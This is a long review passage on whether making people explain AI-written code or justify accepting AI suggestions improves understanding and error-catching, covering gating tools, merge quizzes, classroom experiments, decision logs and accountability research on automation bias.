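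The experiment that found the smaller gap used short tasks, and many of its participants were more experienced, which may explain much of the difference. But Oertel and colleagues also found significantly worse comprehension among people who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task. Requiring an explanation before the code can be used would probably help people like them most, and would help developers who already study the AI's output much less.

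### Did explaining cause the improvement?

Sankaranarayanan argues that the gate caused the benefit because the two AI groups had the same assistant and the same task. That is reasonable if "the gate" means everything that only the gated group received. But the paper attributes the benefit mainly to the mental work of explaining, even though the gated group also received several other things.

The gate also provided tutoring. The 26 participants reached it 172 times and made 412 attempts to pass. If they eventually passed every time, 240 attempts failed, and each failure brought guiding questions from a model that could see the code, or about nine rounds of tutoring per person. Sankaranarayanan thinks the first round often led people to a proper explanation. That is plausible, but it makes the feedback a possible cause of the result.

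The gated group also spent more time with the code. They took about 16 minutes longer to build the page, and the median participant spent 14.2 minutes at the gate. Sankaranarayanan estimated that the gated group spent 36.3 minutes writing code by hand, reading it or answering the gate, compared with 18.5 minutes for the unrestricted group. People might also learn something just from looking at the code for another 18 minutes, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that the pause itself may have contributed.

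The biggest problem is that the gate's question matched the test. The planted bug was a fault in how the page updates its state, and every time the gate appeared, it had asked how the code handles state updates. As Sankaranarayanan puts it, gated participants had to explain "this exact lifecycle" while building. They may have gained a good general understanding of their page, or just a strong hint about where to look. In a survey afterwards, 64% of those who fixed the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan presents this as evidence for the gate, but it fits the hint explanation at least as well.

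A teacher deciding whether to install VibeCheck might not care whether the tutoring, the time or the explaining produced the result, since the tool combines all three. But the teacher should worry that the question was about the same part of the code as the bug, because real bugs can be anywhere. A good next experiment would plant one bug in the state updates and another somewhere unrelated, such as the code that checks for timetable clashes. It could also include one group that has to wait in front of the code for the same amount of time and another that reads a prepared explanation.

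One result hints that reading explanations might be enough. The six people in the unrestricted group who fixed the bug asked the assistant an average of 4.2 questions about how the code worked, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. Sankaranarayanan believes the gate forces careless users to behave like these six, but the six got explanations from the AI, while the gate makes users produce their own. The people who asked how the code worked may already have been better programmers, as with the similar pattern in Shen and Tamkin's recordings.

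### An assistant that withholds the code

An assistant can also make users think by refusing to write the solution. *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested one such assistant, LeetCoach. Its instructions tell it to break problems into steps, ask how the user would approach each step, and never give a complete solution, even if the user demands one. For example, if a user's code fails on a list containing negative numbers, LeetCoach might ask how negative numbers affect the running total.

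Nineteen students each worked on three programming problems, with ten minutes per problem, and used LeetCoach only on the second. The researchers used a short quiz to class nine students as novices and ten as advanced.

The published abstract describes "substantial post-test gains" for novices, though the paper's wording is more cautious. Novices passed more of the automated checks on the last problem than on the first, and both groups needed fewer test runs, but these trends were not statistically significant. While LeetCoach was available, novices improved only slightly and advanced students got marginally worse, and these changes were not significant either.

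Even a significant gain would have been hard to interpret, because there was no control group. Students might have done better on a third problem about the same topic because they had just practised on two others. The researchers also deliberately made the middle problem harder, and no expert checked that the first and last were equally difficult. A separate AI feature that turns rough code into working Python appears to have stayed on throughout, so the last problem may not have been strictly unaided.

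Tran-Le and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the study exploratory. It can't show whether explaining AI-written code helps, because LeetCoach's users had no AI-written solution to explain. They also didn't have to answer the tool's questions before continuing.

Large companies offer similar features. ChatGPT has a study mode that replies with guiding questions, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small but important pieces of the program for the user to write. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), no one has evaluated whether either mode closes the gap between what people build with AI and what they understand.

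### Quizzes before a merge

In professional teams, a programmer usually proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request". A colleague reviews it, and someone then merges it into the main version. Just before the merge is therefore a natural point to require an explanation. The process also gives each change an author and a separate reviewer, both of whom ought to understand it.

*PR Quiz*, a tool by the developer dkamm, tests the reviewer. When the reviewer approves a change, an AI model writes a multiple-choice quiz about it, which the reviewer has to pass before the change can be merged. By default, the tool ignores changes of fewer than 100 lines.

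IslandBytes built Commit Comprehension Gate, which has Anthropic's Claude write three multiple-choice questions about a developer's code and blocks the merge until the developer answers them all correctly (*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*). PR Guard also asks the developer three questions, but the developer answers in free text and an AI model decides whether the answers show understanding (Mohammad, 2025, *PR Guard*).

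| Tool | Who answers | Type of answer | Who or what marks it | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Quiz | Reviewer | Multiple choice | Answer key written by AI | Three attempts and ten minutes by default |
| Commit Comprehension Gate | Author | Multiple choice | Answer key written by AI | Unlimited retries |
| PR Guard | Author | Free text | AI model | The model posts its reason for the fail |
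| VibeCheck | Author | Free text | AI model | Guiding questions, then unlimited retries |

None of the three merge tools' makers reports an experiment on whether the tools help people catch errors or understand code. Testing understanding separately makes sense in principle, because working code is poor evidence that someone understands it. When Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program, the students completed more with GitHub's AI assistant Copilot but understood the program no better.

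PR Quiz and Commit Comprehension Gate use multiple-choice questions, which don't require users to put anything into words, so on a strict definition they don't use forced explanation. A correct choice shows that someone can recognise the right answer when they see it. With the card-payment code, the question might be what happens if the bank doesn't reply, and the developer might correctly choose "the program tries the payment again" without considering whether customers could pay twice. A better question would be what the customer pays if the bank takes the money and then loses its connection. But that question points to the bug, so a developer who answers it correctly might never have thought of that case alone.

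Multiple-choice questions can test more than memory. Seven of the eight questions in the test by Qiao and colleagues were multiple choice, and they covered how the program would behave without a particular block of code and where to look for a bug. Guessing is a bigger weakness, especially when people can retry without penalty. Someone guessing blindly on three questions with four options each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right, which is low enough to be good protection if people had only one try.

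Free text can show more than answers to set questions. A developer who writes "it retries the payment, so we'd better make sure the bank ignores duplicates" has raised a danger that no question mentioned. But a vague answer is hard to mark. "It makes payments more reliable" could come from someone who understands the code but is in a hurry, or from someone who has only read its title. It's also unclear how much people gain from writing explanations. In the calculus experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who wrote them didn't do clearly better afterwards than people who picked them from a list.

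### Mistakes by the AI judge

Both formats depend on an AI model being right, though at different points. With multiple choice, any mistake is in the answer key. When its maker, dkamm, announced PR Quiz in *Show HN*, a July 2025 post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter asked what should happen if the model makes a mistake, and another asked why anyone would expect its answers to be right. dkamm replied to neither, but said that the model was given only the changed code and comments, and would probably write better questions if it also had design documents and the rest of the project.

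A wrong answer key could do real harm in a tool with unlimited retries. A developer who knows the right answer would have to choose a wrong one to get the code merged, and would be practising deferring to an AI against their own judgment.

When users answer in free text, the model judges each answer separately and can get any of them wrong. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) tested a judgment close to the one VibeCheck relies on. First-year engineering students explained short pieces of code in plain English, including one that adds up the positive numbers in a list. Some described the code line by line, while others said what it was for. GPT-4o split each explanation into pieces and matched them to lines of code, and a simple rule classed explanations with many pieces as line by line.

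The result agreed with human judgments 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. When two researchers each marked the same answers to two of the questions, using a slightly finer classification, their kappas were 0.80 and 0.83. VibeCheck's judge has to make a similar distinction without clear guidance, because its scale has no level for an answer that correctly describes every line without connecting them. If it was also wrong 19% of the time, it misjudged about 78 of the 412 attempts.

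When users can retry without limit, passing a bad answer is a more serious error than rejecting a good one. Resubmitting after a wrong rejection takes the user another minute or two. But if each inadequate answer has a one-in-five chance of passing, a user who submits three different ones has a 49% chance of getting through. One participant in the gated group seems to have done something like this. Sankaranarayanan describes this person's explanations as circular and mentions signs of gaming the system, yet the person finished the page, which required passing the gate, and then failed to fix the bug.

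Nobody can count such cases now, because VibeCheck stored the score and length of each explanation but not the text. Without the text, it is also unclear how Sankaranarayanan determined that 62% of rejected answers merely repeated the user's request or the names in the code.

Newer models should do better than GPT-4o. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues had a range of models mark a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two human markers differed from each other by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best model differed from the humans' average by only 1.64. But the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the researchers told the models to be harsh and never give partial credit to code that didn't run, 14 of the 17 openly available models marked very inaccurately, and three of them gave almost everyone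 zero. The leading commercial models became stricter but still marked sensibly. A company that uses an openly available model in its gate should therefore check how the scores change if it toughens the instructions.

That exam tested models on marking code, which may be easier than marking explanations. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), AI and human markers agreed most on questions that required only exact recall of a command. The makers of gates want to judge deeper understanding, which models may mark less reliably. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of short answers, reports that small changes in wording or even punctuation can also alter a model's score.

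Adding another AI judge may not solve this. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), the models' grades for programming assignments agreed with one another much more than with teachers' grades, so two models could easily approve the same bad answer. Smith and a colleague had earlier developed a more promising method, in which an AI writes new code from the student's explanation and the new code is then tested to see whether it behaves like the original. This replaces an opinion with a test, but the line-by-line descriptions pass just as easily as explanations that show real insight. The test also can't catch errors in the original code. If that code charges customers twice, an accurate explanation will produce new code that does the same.

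People can judge the explanations instead, but this takes more staff time. The introductory programming course in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) lets students use AI, but teaching assistants then question them about their programs for about six minutes per task. Students first describe the problem and their solution with the code hidden, then explain the code itself. The interviewer can follow up on a vague answer straight away. In a course with 200 students, however, the interviews for a single task would take about 20 hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar check for AI companies, in which staff explain AI-assisted work to human auditors.

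### Answers written by AI

The most common objection to PR Quiz on Hacker News was that people would have an AI answer the quiz. One commenter joked that someone would launch a tool to do this the following week. dkamm joked back, "Cluely 2.0", a reference to a product known for secretly helping people in job interviews, but offered no solution. Free-text answers are no safer, since chatbots explain code well.

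The other makers offer only limited replies. IslandBytes points out that Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the author's own account, which stops colleagues and automated accounts from answering, but this check can't show where the author got the answers. Mohammad calls the problem obvious and says that PR Guard depends heavily on "developer culture", meaning that it works only in teams whose members want to understand their code.

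The strength of that reply depends on the purpose of the gate. Someone who uses a gate to learn has little reason to cheat. They may learn something even from carefully reading a chatbot's explanation, although the textbook research suggests they would learn more by producing their own. But for an employer who wants proof that a developer understands a change, a pass might mean only that the developer has access to a chatbot. The developers most likely to use a chatbot to pass are those who are too busy to read the code. One commenter on Hacker News wanted to discipline or fire developers who often failed the quizzes, which would give them a stronger reason to have an AI take the quiz.

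The same problem could affect research on gates. Participants in Sankaranarayanan's experiment had a capable AI assistant while they were building, and some may have asked it to help with their explanations. If many did so without reading the result, the experiment may have underestimated how much honest explaining helps. To measure understanding despite this, the experiment tested participants afterwards with the AI switched off. An employer who needs to know what a developer understands will probably have to do the same, or talk to the developer.

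## Justifying each decision to accept or reject an AI suggestion

Users can pass an explanation gate without noticing a bug, so asking them to justify each decision in writing may work better. The best evidence on whether this helps people catch errors comes from the writing exercise that Tao and colleagues built.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

The experiment took place during class in a data science course taken mostly by upper-year undergraduates and master's students. Students had 20 minutes to take a side in a debate about teaching methods and propose a way to test their position with educational data. Tao and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed for each of the proposal's four parts.

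| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Relevant theory that strengthens the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with made-up references |
| Data | Useful details about collecting the data | A data source that has nothing to do with the question |
| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the analysis | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the results |
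| Writing | A fix for a real problem with clarity, organisation or grammar | A structure that puts the hypothesis after a long background section |

Because the model tailored its suggestions to each draft, Tao checked 152 of them by hand. All 76 that were meant to be flawed had the intended flaw, but five of the 76 that were meant to be sound also had problems, such as overstating a theory. The results count rejecting such a suggestion as a bad decision, although it was a good one. This affected few decisions, and presumably affected both groups equally.

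Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The instructors presented the exercise as preparation for a class discussion and didn't tell anyone to look for flaws. A randomly chosen group of 64 students had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a brief reason. Another group of 65 also accepted or rejected each suggestion but didn't give reasons.

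Students who gave no reasons accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who gave reasons accepted 86% of the sound ones and 41% of the flawed ones. The small rise for sound suggestions could easily be chance (p = 0.265). Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws, so the result doesn't depend on one that was easy to spot. Accepting every suggestion would have given four right decisions out of eight. Students who gave no reasons averaged about 4.6, and those who gave reasons averaged about 5.8.

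A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, as is usual in commercial assistants. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons. Deciding separately therefore seems to have made no difference, although Tao and colleagues had expected it to make students more selective. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, but the difference between this and the 31% was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

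### Better judgement or more caution

Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell better judgement from greater caution. In this theory, each suggestion makes an impression on the student, and the student accepts it if the impression is good enough to clear a personal cut-off. Sound suggestions make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Greater caution means a higher cut-off, which reduces acceptance of both kinds. Better discrimination means that sound and flawed suggestions make more distinct impressions. The usual measure of this is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two average impressions in standard deviations:

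d′ = z(share of sound suggestions accepted) − z(share of flawed suggestions accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without reasons, z(81%) is 0.88 and z(65%) is 0.39, so d′ is 0.49. With reasons, z(86%) is 1.08 and z(41%) is −0.23, so d′ is 1.31.

If a student were shown one sound suggestion and one flawed one, the sound one would seem better 64% of the time with a d′ of 0.49 and 82% of the time with a d′ of 1.31. If writing reasons had only made students more cautious, d′ would have stayed at 0.49. Cutting acceptance of flawed suggestions to 41% would then have reduced acceptance of sound ones to about 60%, rather than the 86% observed.

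These values of d′ are only illustrative, because they come from pooled rates. The theory describes one person with one cut-off, and averaging across people with different cut-offs can hide how well each of them discriminates. Suppose two students both have a d′ of 1. One is lenient and accepts 98% of sound suggestions and 84% of flawed ones, while the other is strict and accepts 16% and 2%. Their average rates are 57% and 43%, which give a d′ of only 0.34. Calculating d′ for each student and then averaging wouldn't work well here either, because each student judged only four suggestions of each kind, and anyone who accepted all four sound ones has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite.

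Students' cut-offs clearly differed in this experiment, since 30 of the 129 in the main comparison accepted everything. The published percentages imply that the other students accepted about 73% of sound suggestions and 49% of flawed ones when they didn't have to give reasons, and 83% and 30% when they did. That makes d′ about 0.61 without the requirement and 1.49 with it. This comparison is no longer properly randomised, because the requirement may have changed who accepted everything. But it suggests that the improvement didn't come only from fewer students accepting everything.

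Tao and colleagues dealt with the problem using a statistical model that allows for each student's general readiness to accept suggestions. The model compares odds, which are the chance of accepting a suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it. Without reasons, a student's odds of accepting a sound suggestion were about 2.9 times the odds of accepting a flawed one. With reasons, they were about 16 times as high. The second ratio is 5.6 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11. The two ratios convert to d′ values of approximately 0.6 without reasons and 1.6 with them. The pooled figures therefore probably understate how well both groups told sound suggestions from flawed ones, but they give a fair idea of the improvement.

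### What the students wrote

The students' reasons were less impressive than their decisions. Tao and colleagues categorised the 256 reasons students gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. When students accepted one, the most common kind of reason was vague approval, such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable".

Others relied on a general rule without checking whether it applied. One student accepted an invented theory with the reason "Extra evidence always nice". Students also assumed that more data would make a study more credible, even when the data had nothing to do with their question. Seven of the reasons for accepting the unsuitable structure repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow or make the proposal easier to read. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" about all four flawed suggestions, so they correctly rejected all four without showing that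 they had noticed anything wrong.

Students who rejected a flawed suggestion often didn't identify the flaw. The table shows how many of the 64 students did so for each suggestion. A reason could fall into more than one category.

| Flaw | Reasons that identified it | Most common other reason for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misapplied theory | 14 | It contradicts or doesn't fit the student's argument (24) |
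| Irrelevant data source | 20 | It's unnecessary (16) |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | 22 | It's unnecessary (8) |
| Unsuitable structure | 9 cited the conventions of proposals, 8 the task's requirements | It's unnecessary (12) |

Of the 14 students who doubted the invented theory, some tried to look up the theory or the journal and found nothing. Others noticed that the theory conflicted with what they knew about learning, and a few said they would need to read more before trusting it.

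Eighteen of the 24 students who objected that the theory didn't suit their argument gave no other reason. One asked, "Why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" This reasoning happened to produce the right decision, but it would also lead students to accept an invented theory that supported their side and to reject a real objection that a good proposal ought to answer. Someone who counts only decisions would record 18 successes, although these students may have learned nothing about checking sources.

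The counts are also fairly subjective. Tao sorted most of the answers, knowing what each flaw was, and the other two researchers discussed the categories without independently coding the answers. The researchers didn't analyse students' reasons for accepting or rejecting sound suggestions, so it's unclear whether students wrote better reasons when the advice was good.

### How weak reasons can accompany better decisions

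The contrast between the reasons and the decisions is partly a result of which answers the researchers examined. The vaguest answers came from students who had accepted a flawed suggestion, so the requirement had not prevented their error. Students who rejected a flawed suggestion gave specific reasons more often. A short answer can also follow careful thought. A student who writes "I don't need it" may have compared the suggestion with the draft line by line but had little incentive to describe this in an ungraded exercise.

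It's also possible that writing the reasons did little and that something else about the requirement improved the decisions. Typing takes time, and students who didn't accept everything took a median of about five minutes over the eight decisions with reasons, compared with two minutes without. They may have used the extra time to reread the suggestions. The requirement may also have made students pay more attention, since it's hard to write even a few words about a suggestion without looking at it. Or students may have inferred from the request that some of the suggestions were bad, because people seldom have to defend an obviously safe choice.

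Tao and colleagues argue that doubt can't be the whole explanation, because students went on accepting the sound suggestions. This is good evidence against general suspicion, which would have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too. But doubt or extra time could also lead students to check the suggestions and reject mainly the flawed ones. So students' better discrimination doesn't show that putting their reasons into words helped them. Tao and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the time and effort spent writing them, yet they also call "demanding an articulation of reasoning" the effective ingredient, which their evidence doesn't establish.

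Extra groups could help distinguish between these explanations. Tao and colleagues propose a group that would write for the same amount of time without evaluating the AI's suggestion. The other three groups in the table would be just as easy to add.

| What students do before each decision | What it would mean if they discriminated as well as students who write reasons |
|---|---|
| Wait for as long as a reason usually takes | Extra time is enough |
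| Write down which sentence of the draft the suggestion would change | Time, attention and typing are enough |
| Read a warning that several suggestions contain serious mistakes | Doubt is enough |
| Think of a reason without writing it | Reasoning helps, but nobody has to write it down |

If waiting works as well as writing a justification, designers could lock the button for a few seconds and spare users the typing. If the reasoning itself helps, it would make more sense to improve the question so that "worth adding" no longer seems like an adequate answer.

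### How far the result applies

Half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current assistant would normally produce. Tao and colleagues chose this proportion to observe enough errors in one session, and they warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. Writing reasons would also prevent fewer errors if flawed suggestions were rarer. In the experiment, a student who wrote eight reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, a user would have to write 100 reasons to avoid accepting 1.2 flawed suggestions. Users might also accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions if they rarely found any when checking.

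The evidence also comes from a single session in one course, whose students regularly discussed technology in education. If students had to justify their decisions in every assignment, they might be pasting in the same few phrases by the tenth.

Asking people for reasons, like any compulsory pause, probably helps most when they know enough to use it. Tao and colleagues worry that it might therefore widen the gap between well-prepared students and others. They couldn't test this because the exercise was anonymous and they hadn't measured what each student knew beforehand.

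The experiment didn't measure learning. Students took no later test without the AI, so it's unknown whether they became better at writing proposals, or at judging suggestions when no longer asked for reasons. Tao and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the revised drafts.

There was also a technical error. Students in the third group who chose to accept some of the suggestions couldn't select more than one, so only their first choice, between all, none and some, is usable. The experiment therefore shows how much written reasons add to separate decisions, but not how many flawed suggestions students would accept with an ordinary assistant. Requiring separate decisions with written reasons may have about the same benefit over an ordinary assistant as over separate decisions alone, since almost equal shares of students accepted everything with and without separate decisions, but nobody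 has measured this.

### Decision logs in university courses

Some courses have students log their reasons over a whole term. This could show whether the benefit lasts, but the published studies lack the necessary comparisons.

In *From tool to scaffold*, Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues (2026) studied 53 Saudi undergraduates in an academic English course. One class of 31 used AI and kept logs of their prompts, the AI's answers, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting its suggestions. They also learned to design prompts, compare outlines, check citations and use AI responsibly. The other class of 22 followed the same syllabus without any of this. After 11 weeks, the class with logs averaged 15.2 out of 20 on a timed essay, compared with 11.9 for the other class. On a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, the averages were 89.8 and 56.2 out of 100.

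The logs were one part of a large package, so these differences don't show what effect the logs had. In the questionnaire, students also rated how well they did things that only one class had practised. Alshehri and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper bound. They say the essay markers did not know which class each student was in, but later list the lack of blind marking as a limitation.

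The questionnaire data have a more serious problem. The class without AI gained an average of 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Since scores are whole numbers, this is possible only if 21 of the 22 students had the same total at the end of the course as at the start, and the other gained one point. People hardly ever answer 20 questions that consistently 11 weeks apart, so there may be a mistake in the data or in the reporting. The result deserves little weight until someone explains the pattern.

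The Australian decision logs come from Elkhodr and Gide, two lecturers at CQUniversity. In *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy* (2026), they recommend basing 70% of the mark on the documented process and 30% on the finished product. They also recommend requiring students to reject a minimum number of the AI's suggestions, so that nobody can pass by accepting everything.

When students have to reject a set number of AI suggestions, it is hard to learn anything from how many they reject. In *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2025), groups of students designed a supermarket kiosk for elderly customers and asked an AI to criticise it. Each group had to log exactly ten of the AI's suggestions, adopting four, modifying three and rejecting three, and write at least 50 words defending each decision. Some rejections were sensible,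 such as turning down live chat because the kiosk would have no staff. But a group with nine good suggestions among its ten would have had to reject at least two of them. Students can meet a quota like this without getting any better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The same problem affects another exercise in the study, in which the AI turned students' descriptions of a process into a diagram and the students had to find at least eight errors in it. Elkhodr and Gide report that all 13 groups at the main campus found several errors. But the 104 corrections they analysed average exactly eight per group, so the groups apparently stopped once they had met the requirement.

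The quality of the reasons is more informative. At that campus, four groups gave strong reasons, seven gave adequate ones, and two gave weak ones or none, even though the work counted towards their marks. There was no comparison group without logs, so we can't tell whether keeping a log improved anyone's judgement.

Teachers can still use logs to see what students notice. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) does this with the AI journals of 145 first-year students at the University of Sydney, separating complaints that the AI's output was incorrect from complaints that it didn't suit the task. This distinction is useful because the irrelevant data source in Tao and colleagues' experiment could have been a good source for another study. But the journals contain students' own accounts of what they did, so they can't reveal the errors that students missed.

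It's also hard to tell whether a log is a true record. In *Teaching students to think with AI* (March 2026), Elkhodr and Gide reported improvements of up to 87% in performance and 78% in critical thinking from their teaching method as a whole, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the log. A few months later, they published a much less encouraging audit of the logs themselves, *Embedding assurance within learning* (2026).

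The audit covered 25 group reports on the security risks of a fictional healthcare company. For each risk, students had to record the AI's rating, their own rating and a reason for any change. They also had to attach the full conversation with the AI, so that their log could be checked against it. In several reports, students wrote that the AI had underestimated a risk, but the attached conversation contained no rating for that risk.

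A marker could mostly follow the records in only three of the 25 reports, and there was no report in which the marker could trace every claim to something the AI had written. Many of the reasons could have applied to almost any risk. One was that the AI had underestimated the risk "due to the complexity of the healthcare environment". Elkhodr and Gide can't say whether students invented these entries, forgot to save some of their conversations or ran out of time. One person designed the assignment, taught both courses and did the audit, with no independent check. But that person had also led the development of the method, so they had little reason to want this result.

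Checking the logs roughly doubled the marking time. The logs also penalised honest students, who had to save and cross-reference long conversations, while others could have an AI write a tidy set of reasons in a few minutes. Elkhodr and Gide concluded that a log written at home can't show on its own that the judgement was the student's. They have since added a short supervised session in which students defend their decisions in person.

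## The effect of knowing that someone will read the reasons

A supervised session like the one Elkhodr and Gide introduced includes a person who listens to the reasons and can question them, unlike a log written at home. Asking for a reason can make people think, because they need something to write. It can also make them accountable, if they expect someone to read the reason and judge them by it. Either effect can occur without the other. A private note may prompt thought even though nobody will read it, and a clerk who knows that a supervisor will ask about one decision in ten is accountable without writing anything.

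Tao and colleagues' exercise was anonymous and ungraded, so accountability probably explains little of the improvement in the students' decisions. Writing down reasons can therefore help even if nobody reads them, at least for one session. Knowing that someone will read them might help more, or make the benefit last, but it can also lead people to write what the reader wants to hear.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

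*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability tends to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect to be asked more about how they decided than about how things turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

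Each of these conditions removes an easy alternative to checking the decision. Suppose an AI tool advises a claims handler at an insurance company to refuse a claim. If the handler refuses it and only then learns that a manager wants reasons, the natural response is to look for arguments in favour of the refusal, which can entrench a mistake. If the handler knows in advance that the manager championed the AI tool, the easy response is to agree with the tool. If the manager looks only at results, such as whether the customer later sues, the handler has a reason to choose whichever option is least likely to attract blame. But if the handler knows that the manager will ask "What did you check before you decided?" and doesn't know which decision the manager would prefer, the handler can prepare only by checking something.

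Whether people know their audience's views matters because people want approval. One of the two basic assumptions of an essay by Tetlock, as summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, is that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. When they know what their audience thinks, they can get approval without thinking very hard. *Do the Right Thing* observed something like this outside the usual student samples, among staff from several advertising agencies who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the groups they answered to would find acceptable. Hall (2015) lists other drawbacks that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and wasted resources.

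When people are required to explain their use of AI, who reads the explanation matters as much as what the question asks. If a company announces a target for AI use and then has managers read employees' reasons for rejecting AI suggestions, employees can tell that it prefers them to accept the suggestions. Their reasons might still look thoughtful, because accountability can change what people say without changing how they think. To find out whether employees caught more errors, the company would have to check their decisions.

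The effect is less clear when the reader is a program, as with VibeCheck. Wilkins noted in a 2019 thesis that accountability research had mostly studied people dealing with other people. A user may not care about a language model's respect and may only want it to unlock the window.

### Pilots and students with automated aids

Experiments on automation bias in the 1990s tested accountability using tasks with known right answers. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how often people made mistakes in such a task when no one tried to make them accountable. Eighty students used flight simulation software to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

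The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Students with it missed 2.44 and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted those instructions. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

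These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still often failed to check it. A warning that AI makes mistakes may do little for people like this, who already know this and need a reason to check.

Accountability might encourage people to check automated output. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it and made significantly fewer automation errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern for people who felt accountable for their accuracy or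 performance. The two reports share four researchers and appear to describe overlapping work, so they provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would.

These results also come from comparing people who felt accountable with people who didn't, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Conscientious people probably feel more accountable and also check more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation bias* that trying to create accountability among pilots made no significant difference to performance. But as before, the pilots who reported feeling accountable did better. The attempt may have failed because professional pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions added little.

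In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task. That makes sense, because someone who has to answer for keeping a cursor on a target has no extra reason to check the automated aid. An employer who requires written reasons but judges staff on how many cases they close should expect the same problem.

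*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the idea that accountability matters most with a poor aid. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so this result needs repeating.

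The evidence with AI is more limited. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins) asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. Accountability led people to share more, but sharing with an agent is different from noticing its mistakes.

Generative AI also has no equivalent of the gauges. The students could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at another part of the screen, but someone who doubts a chatbot's legal advice may need an hour in a library to check it.

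### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

The strongest field test of a justification box took place in doctors' practices and involved no AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2016) tested three interventions meant to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for adults with colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics don't cure. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. Each practice was randomly assigned zero to three of the interventions.

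The "accountable justification" intervention appeared in the software doctors used to order drugs. A doctor who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the doctor left the box empty, a note that no justification had been given appeared in the record instead. A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

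Another intervention, also on screen, only suggested other treatments. The third was a monthly email comparing each doctor's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates. All the clinicians, including the control group, received education about the prescribing guidelines.

The researchers then followed the practices for a year after the interventions stopped, as CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

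| Share of visits with an inappropriate antibiotic | Start of trial | End of trial | End of trial, as estimated in the follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
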